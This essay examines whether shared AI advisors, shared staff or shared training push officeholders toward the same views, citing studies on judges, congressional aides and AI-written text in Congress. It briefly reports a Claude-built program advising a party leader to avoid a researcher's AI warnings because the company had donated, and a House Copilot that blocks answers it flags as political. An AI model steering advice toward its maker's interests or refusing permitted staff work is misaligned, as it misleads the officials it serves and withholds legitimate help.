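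Politicians can respond to corrections about people other than their own voters. In *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*, Druckman, Kang and colleagues found that correcting legislators' mistaken beliefs about people in the other party reduced the legislators' support for such practices.

### Letters that AI writes and sorts

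Congressional offices lack regular polls, so they learn about voters largely from those who write or call. Staff told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that they log nearly every call, email and letter in a database, group them by issue, and count how many are for and against a bill. These counts often go into the advice a member receives on how to vote.

Staff also judge letters by who sent them. In an experiment within the survey, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill and said how well the letters represented their constituents' opinions. Of those told that the writers worked for a large local company, 62% thought the letters very or somewhat representative, compared with 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of a citizens' group. Each version had only 17 to 36 respondents, so the percentages are uncertain.

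In a 2020 experiment, state legislators replied to AI-written emails at nearly the same rate as to human-written ones. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They had students write advocacy letters on six issues, used these to train OpenAI's GPT-3 to write more, and sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators. Response rates to the human and AI emails differed by about 2%, and on gun control and health policy they were virtually identical. The experiment measured replies, so it doesn't show whether offices counted the emails as public opinion.

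GPT-3 is now long out of date, and constituents themselves write with AI. About half of the emails reaching one Labour MP's office in Britain now involve it in some form, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). Most of these people presumably hold the opinions they send, but an assistant can suggest topics that writers then adopt, as the essay experiment showed. If voters in Boyd's district and Ames's state draft their letters with the same model, the two offices may start to receive the same reasons, even when most of Boyd's writers oppose the bill and most of Ames's support it.

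Congressional offices have also begun using AI to handle constituent mail. In December 2025, the head of the House Digital Service, which builds software for members, told a House subcommittee that AI was helping offices draft form letters and that future tools could categorise and sort mail (Ward, 2025, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*). By August 2026, The Washington Post reported that lawmakers and staff were using AI to sort constituent mail. Staff may use a chatbot to draft a reply, but House guidance forbids them to enter constituents' information. Many staff don't know the rules, and nobody the Post asked could name anyone the House or Senate had disciplined for breaking them.

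So far each House office studies trends in its own mail by hand. Ward proposed a secure store of constituent data that approved tools could use if each member agreed, and suggested analysing letters across the whole House. An email asking an office to cosponsor a bill might also show the aide that over 500 constituents had written about the subject, with a breakdown of their views. A pilot project already sorts constituents' requests for help by federal agency and type of problem for 14 offices.

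Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has gone further. Wilson (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, told the same subcommittee that people there can comment on draft laws online and that some drafts attract tens of thousands of comments. An AI tool called Ulysses 6 groups similar comments and shows legislators the main arguments for and against.

With a tool like this, each office would still receive its own constituents' letters, but the same model would classify them all. Suppose many people write that they want the police to stop attacks but don't want anyone searching their phone records. If the model counts these letters as support for the phone-records bill, every office's tally will move in the same direction, much as state politicians' estimates did in 2014. If it counts them as opposition, every tally will be wrong in the other direction. Aides who sort letters by hand make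 mistakes too, but two offices are less likely to make the same ones.

### Voters who follow their representatives

Voters can keep officeholders' positions different only if their own opinions don't simply follow the officeholder's. *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers* (2025) tested this in Switzerland, where parliamentary decisions often go to a referendum. It covered 254 proposals between 1996 and 2023 and used very close elections, in which it is nearly random whether a supporter or an opponent of a policy wins the seat. One more supporter among a constituency's representatives raised the share of its voters who backed the proposal by 6.9 percentage points, which would turn 47% support into about 54%.

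The effect was largest when the proposal had little media coverage and the campaigns spent heavily. A shared advisor probably also influences officeholders most on these little-known questions. If it persuades several representatives to support an obscure proposal, their voters may follow them, and the representatives will face little opposition at home that might make them reconsider.

For *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler randomly assigned the content of letters that American legislators sent to constituents. Voters often adopted the position their legislator announced, and they did not rate legislators lower for taking positions they had opposed. This is some evidence against the idea that voters punish legislators who drift from their views, though the test was mild because no rival candidate was using the position in an attack.

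Representatives' influence on their voters can also keep districts apart. When representatives disagree, each draws their own voters further towards their side, which then gives them a reason not to concede.

Voters ask chatbots about politics too, and the conversations can change their opinions. That wouldn't necessarily make constituencies more alike. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, chatbots changed opinions without narrowing the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Voters' circumstances would also still differ, and the same tariff can cost a farmer money and save a car worker's job.

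### Judges and appointed officials

Madison wanted a different protection for judges, permanent tenure, which he thought would soon free them from any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. US federal judges still hold office for life unless Congress removes them, although judges in many states face elections. A federal judge has no voters for an AI advisor to misdescribe, but also none to object if the judge starts giving privacy too little weight. The losing party can appeal, but the higher court may consult the same model. Judges can still differ for other reasons, such as their legal philosophies and earlier careers, though many have shared much of their training.

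Ministers and agency heads usually answer to the person who appointed them, so their ambition ties them to that person's goals. This helps keep a president's officials from wanting the same things as an opposition Congress, but it does little to keep them from wanting the same things as one another.

Appointed officials also have to guess what the public thinks, usually without an election to correct them. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Alex Furnas described a large and persistent "false consensus effect" among political elites, who tend to believe the public shares their opinions. If an AI advisor changes these officials' opinions, they may assume the public has changed its mind too.

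### Incentives that an advisor can't easily change

An advisor can't change who votes for an officeholder, when the election falls or who can dismiss a minister, and it can't hide every result. If the farm bill lowers farmers' incomes, they will notice, and a challenger will have a strong reason to tell them who voted for it. But this correction comes after the law has passed, and it works best for large, visible losses. Few voters may have an opinion on a bill about fishing nets or hear how their representative voted on it.

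Officeholders' interest in their own powers is probably even harder to change, because they don't need a poll to know what those powers are. A committee chair may accept all of a chatbot's arguments for a housing bill and still fight a clause that gives another committee authority over housing. This kind of resistance is close to what Madison had in mind. It protects the public only when a harmful proposal also threatens an officeholder's powers, and many harmful proposals don't.

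Donors also differ between offices, and they influence more than campaigns. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues estimated that 45% of senior aides had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a group that had given money to their member. They asked indirectly, so that no aide had to admit this individually. The sample was small, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

An advisor can also serve an officeholder's ambition. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) describes Caucus Pulse, a program that a staffer for House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries built largely with Claude. According to the *Washington Sun*, it tracked factions among House Democrats and recorded which members defended Jeffries against racist attacks. After a former Anthropic researcher publicly warned about AI, the program advised Jeffries to seek hearings rather than a bill. It also suggested that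 he avoid echoing the researcher's concerns, because the company had donated to Democrats. Jeffries' office said he did not know about the program and never used its material.

A similar program for a Republican leader would track different factions and donors, and might give the opposite advice even if it ran on the same model. But a company that gave money to both parties could lead both programs to recommend caution.

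## Officials who shared training, staff or AI tools

Outside experiments, researchers have studied officials who shared a training course, members of staff or AI tools for years at a time. Nobody assigned these influences at random, so researchers have to separate their effects from whatever led the officials to share them.

### An economics course for judges

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started a two- to three-week economics course for US federal judges. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. By the early 1990s almost half of sitting federal judges had attended.

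The lecturers included the economists Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, and the course covered subjects such as supply and demand, property rights, regulation and statistics. It drew on "law and economics", a school of legal thought in which rules are judged mainly by whether their benefits outweigh their costs. Scholars in this field often criticised labour and environmental regulation for its unintended costs. They also argued that severe punishment can deter crime even when few offenders get caught.

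Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied whether the course changed how judges wrote and ruled. They used about 200,000 federal appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from trial courts from 1992 to 2003.

Ash and colleagues compared each judge's record before and after the course, then compared that change with the change among colleagues on the same court who took the course in other years. They didn't compare attendees with judges who never went, because the two groups differed even before the course. Suppose Judge Adams took it in 1980 and voted against regulators in 50% of cases before and 70% after. Judge Baker, who didn't go until 1986, moved from 50% to 55% over the same years. The estimated effect is 20 − 5 = 15 points. Comparing Adams with her own past removes the influence of anything about her that stays the same, such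 as her upbringing. Subtracting Baker's change removes the influence of anything that affected the whole court, such as a new law. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so Adams should not have received an unusual mix.

The method would still fail if judges signed up just as their views were changing. But places went to whoever applied first, and from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so judges could not freely choose which year to attend. Among judges who attended, the appointing president's party did not predict when they went.

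| Change after the course (appeals courts) | Within six years | Over all years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | +0.03 (could be zero) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points | +17 points |

In the trial courts, judges who had taken the course became 6 percentage points more likely to impose a prison sentence. Their sentences also became about 20% longer, although that estimate is less reliable.

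Ash and colleagues measured language by scoring how close each opinion's vocabulary came to a list of terms such as "externality", "efficiency" and "transaction costs". The course's effect was strongest before 1987, at about half a standard deviation, and it disappeared when the comparison included judges who never attended. Those judges seem to have been learning economics from other sources, so the course may have given some judges the vocabulary a few years before the rest of the judiciary picked it up.

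The change in votes lasted longer, and including the judges who never attended reduces it only to about 10 points. There are other reasons for caution, though, and the direction of the change is more credible than its size. In the main analysis, judges already seemed to be turning against the agencies in the three years before they took the course, although this trend disappears in several alternative versions. The effect also disappears if every vote counts equally, which gives more influence to busy courts and to later years, when the effect was weaker. And 87% of the votes in the data went against the agencies, so a judge with an average record could move only 13 points further against them.

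### What the course changed in a judge's thinking

The votes and sentences are evidence that judges changed how they decided cases as well as how they wrote about them. They don't show whether the judges' beliefs changed, their priorities changed, or both. The course could have changed beliefs, such as what a regulation costs. It could also have changed how much weight judges gave to efficiency, because it treated efficiency as the main purpose of law.

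Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". Yet he said the course had led him to measure the cost of a social good against the gain, which he had never thought through before. His account suggests that he kept his goals but began to give weight to their cost. Paul Michel, an appeals judge, said the course gave him "a principled basis for deciding close cases". A modest change in how a judge weighs competing considerations would matter most in such cases.

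Ash and colleagues found no increase in statistical language after the course. Judges seem to have taken away economic concepts more than methods for testing them, so the course may have worked partly by framing issues in economic terms. It stayed within mainstream economics, and its lecturers included liberals. But George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that the liberal economists had to lecture on topics far from their own work. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," he wrote. If Priest is right, the organisers tilted the course by choosing who taught what, and no one had to say anything false.

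The sentencing results are a small test of whether the course's content mattered. Friedman wanted to legalise drugs, and the course raised the probability of prison by about 5 percentage points for drug crimes and 8 for other crimes. The smaller rise for drug crimes fits the idea that judges absorbed particular arguments, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether judges of different parties moved closer together

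Both Democratic and Republican appointees attended, though Republican appointees were slightly more likely to go. The 16-point rise is an average across all the judges who attended, and very different outcomes can produce the same average. In this invented example, the average rises from 50% to 66% in every case.

| Votes against the agencies | Democratic appointees | Republican appointees | Gap |
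|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| After, with a common shift | 56% | 76% | 20 points |
| After, with convergence | 66% | 66% | 0 points |
| After, with the parties moving apart | 46% | 86% | 40 points |

When Ash and colleagues allowed each party's appointees a separate trend from year to year, the estimate stayed at about 17 points. A general drift among Republican appointees therefore doesn't explain it. But the estimate is an average, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the parties stayed the same, narrowed or widened.

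Republican appointees who took the course were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, but Democratic appointees were not. The course seems to have drawn Republican appointees into a group that could keep influencing them, so it may not have shifted both parties' appointees equally.

The course may also have divided judges of the same party. While only half of the judges had attended, any change in their votes made them differ from colleagues who had not attended. Ash and colleagues found little evidence that judges passed the ideas on to others on the same court. A chatbot that only some officeholders use could divide them in the same way, even if it gave every user the same answer.

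The votes against regulators also affected a check on power, because appeals courts can overturn an agency's decisions. In *Matter of Bell Petroleum Services* (1993), for example, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted local companies to pay for a new water supply after groundwater became contaminated. Judge E. Grady Jolly, who had taken the course, rejected the agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious". One ruling can't show what the course did, but the average results suggest that it made this check stricter, which helped companies challenging regulations and harmed people who relied on them.

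Even so, the course explains only a small part of the courts' shift to the right. From the mid-1970s to the early 2000s, appeals judges became about 20 percentage points more likely to vote in a conservative direction. Ash and colleagues multiplied their most cautious estimate of the course's effect on economics cases, 5 points, by the 40% of judges who had attended. That gives 2 points, or a tenth of the rise.

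### Staff who work for more than one legislator

Aides tell members of Congress much of what they know about a bill, so an aide who changes jobs can bring the same advice to a second office. Montgomery and Nyhan, in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, tested whether this makes the two members vote alike, using employment records for seven Congresses from 1997 to 2011. They counted two members as linked if the same person had held a senior or policy job with both during the current Congress or the previous two.

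Montgomery and Nyhan predicted each member's left-right voting score from party, race, gender and how the district had voted for president, then added the average score of the members linked to that office. The coefficient on that average was 0.028, so a member whose linked colleagues averaged one point more conservative would be expected to score 0.028 points more conservative. In the Congress of 2005 to 2007, the standard deviation of Democrats' scores was about half a point, and a difference of that size among linked colleagues would go with a change of little more than 0.01. The effect was detectable only when the links included policy aides, whose main job is to follow individual bills, and not when they included only chiefs of staff and other senior aides.

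Offices with similar views may hire similar people. To test this, Montgomery and Nyhan repeated the analysis with lower-level staff, who may also prefer a like-minded employer but have little say over votes. If like-minded hiring fully explained the original result, these staff should have produced the same pattern. The estimate for them was 0.006, much smaller than the original 0.028 but too uncertain to rule out an effect of the same size. Montgomery and Nyhan concede that like-minded hiring explains at least part of their result.

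The study could not test whether shared staff bring the parties together, because fewer than 50 of the 12,938 senior and policy aides had worked for members of both. A chatbot company sells the same product to both parties, so a shared AI advisor could connect offices across party lines, which shared staff almost never do.

Landgrave (2021), in *Essays on State Legislative Staffers*, examined a closer form of sharing, in which two or three legislators have the same personal aide at the same time. This is normal in the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, always within one party. Landgrave compared how often pairs of legislators who shared an aide acted the same way on recorded votes with how often other pairs from the same party did. Pairs who shared an aide agreed less often, by about 1 percentage point in Arizona, 2 in Indiana and 5 in New Mexico. Only the New Mexico difference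 was statistically significant.

Here, too, similar legislators may end up with the same aide. A central office assigns staff, but legislators may be able to request a particular aide. In Arizona, two members from the same district were 13 percentage points more likely than other pairs to share an aide, and in New Mexico, two Hispanic members were 4 points more likely to. Such similarities should make pairs who share an aide vote more alike even if the aide has no influence, so the absence of extra agreement is fairly strong evidence that shared aides did not align votes in these states.

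Landgrave also looked at pairs of legislators who would share an aide in the next session, or the next year in Indiana, since an aide who has not arrived can't have influenced anyone. Across the three states, these pairs already agreed about 5 points less often than other pairs in their party. Once the analysis accounted for this, currently sharing an aide was associated with almost no difference in agreement overall. The lower agreement probably comes from the legislators rather than the aides, though Landgrave makes no claim about cause.

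It is less certain why policy aides might influence votes in Congress but not in these states. Landgrave argues that aides need specialised knowledge, wide contacts and the legislators' trust to have influence. In the US House about 20% of personal staff are new in each session, compared with 38% in Arizona, 39% in Indiana and 76% in New Mexico. A national association of state legislatures advises staff to keep a "wall of confidentiality" between the legislators they serve. Some aides told Landgrave that they worked for one legislator in the morning and another in the afternoon.

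Montgomery and Nyhan suggest two ways in which an aide who changes jobs could make offices more alike. The aide may give the new employer the same advice as the old one, or may keep in touch with former colleagues and coordinate with them. A chatbot can give the same advice to far more offices, but it doesn't normally tell one office what another is planning. Two legislators who use the same model may therefore hear the same arguments without the cooperation that an aide who has worked for both can arrange.

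### Where staff have the most influence

Kao and Ji (2025), in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*, object that Montgomery and Nyhan had to assume that staff end up in offices as if at random, after controlling for measurable differences. Kao and Ji instead followed about 2,800 House aides who changed offices between 2016 and 2022. If office B writes more bills after an aide arrives from office A, and office A writes fewer, the aide was probably responsible for some of those bills. By this method, staff account for about 40% of the difference between offices that write many bills and offices that write few. The number of bills changed only after the aide arrived, which is evidence against the idea that aides move to offices already becoming more active.

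Kao and Ji then asked who determines where an office's bills fall politically, using the bills that reached a recorded vote. On the usual left-right scale, representatives accounted for about 70% of the differences between offices and essentially all of the differences within a party. On a second scale, which captures disagreements that don't follow the left-right divide, staff accounted for 78%. That figure is only a rough guide because scholars find the second scale hard to interpret, but the pattern fits Christian Fong's finding that colleagues' expertise influences votes on the many technical questions that come before Congress.

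Representatives' positions on the left-right scale closely tracked Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote in their districts, while their aides' positions did not. Kao and Ji think elections explain the difference, because only representatives face voters. Voters may also elect people who already share their views. Either way, the result supports the claim that constituencies keep officeholders' positions apart on the issues that divide the parties, and it suggests that a shared advisor would have more influence on other issues.

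Kao and Ji also estimated that staff make representatives' bills 22% more moderate within each party. With a different way of estimating each bill's position, the effect fell to about 4%, which could be due to chance. The evidence that staff pull representatives towards the centre is therefore weak.

### AI-written text in Congress

Since ChatGPT's release, members of both parties have shared AI tools as well as facts and staff. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker checked for AI writing in the Congressional Record, the official account of what Congress says and does, and in every bill since January 2023. The detection program he used, Pangram, flagged about 25% of the documents in the Record's most recent three months. AI had largely written about 26% of "extensions of remarks", which are written statements that members submit for publication, often to congratulate someone. Only about 3%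 of floor speeches were largely AI-written, although many more included some AI text.

Decker then asked Claude to rate each text on five scales, including economic and social ideology. Within both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive than other text, even after he adjusted for each member's own ideology. The difference was about 30% of the gap between the parties.

If AI shifts both parties' texts by the same amount in the same direction, they do not converge. But if a Republican office used AI and its Democratic counterpart did not, the Republican office would sound more like the Democrats than before.

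Decker found a smaller shift in legislation, but it seemed to come from resolutions. The ideology of substantive bills did not change, and members who used AI did not introduce more bills once he accounted for how many they had introduced before. The clearest change was in style. AI-written speeches were longer, used "we" more than "I" and referred less often to particular bills.

Members may also use AI for some subjects more than others. Decker suspects that the progressive lean comes partly from the companies' writing style and partly from which texts members choose to write with AI. An office might use a chatbot for a tribute to a local nurse but write its own speech on border security. The AI-written texts would then look more progressive even if the chatbot added no slant. Controlling for the member's ideology would not remove this difference in subject.

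The measurements are also uncertain. Pangram says it avoids false positives, but one reader of the post questioned whether any detector can avoid them entirely. A detector also can't identify a speech if a chatbot supplied the argument and an aide wrote the words, as happened with topics in the essay experiment. And because Claude did the scoring, some of the apparent lean could come from how Claude reads text that it or a similar model wrote.

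Decker originally reported that aides brought their AI use with them when they changed offices, but he withdrew this finding after discovering a mistake. The post's introduction still includes the finding. His analysis had not removed the general rise in AI use over time. When every office uses more AI each quarter, any aide who changes jobs will seem to bring AI to the new office. With the mistake corrected, there was no evidence that aides took the habit to their new offices. In the study of judges, subtracting Baker's change from Adams's guards against the same kind of error.

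Decker concludes that AI has not influenced legislation so far, but his results support a narrower claim because he measured the average ideology of bills, which can hide convergence between the parties. He did not examine how members voted, which options they left out of their bills or what they believed about them.

A staff member of the POPVOX Foundation, which tracks AI use in Congress, argued in a comment on the post that counting bills also misses effects on oversight, the quality of legislation and help for constituents. She added that, according to congressional staff, the House version of Copilot sometimes blocks answers it flags as political. If that leads offices to use AI mainly for tributes and congratulations, the AI-written text in the Record will mostly be the kind least likely to affect anyone's policy position.
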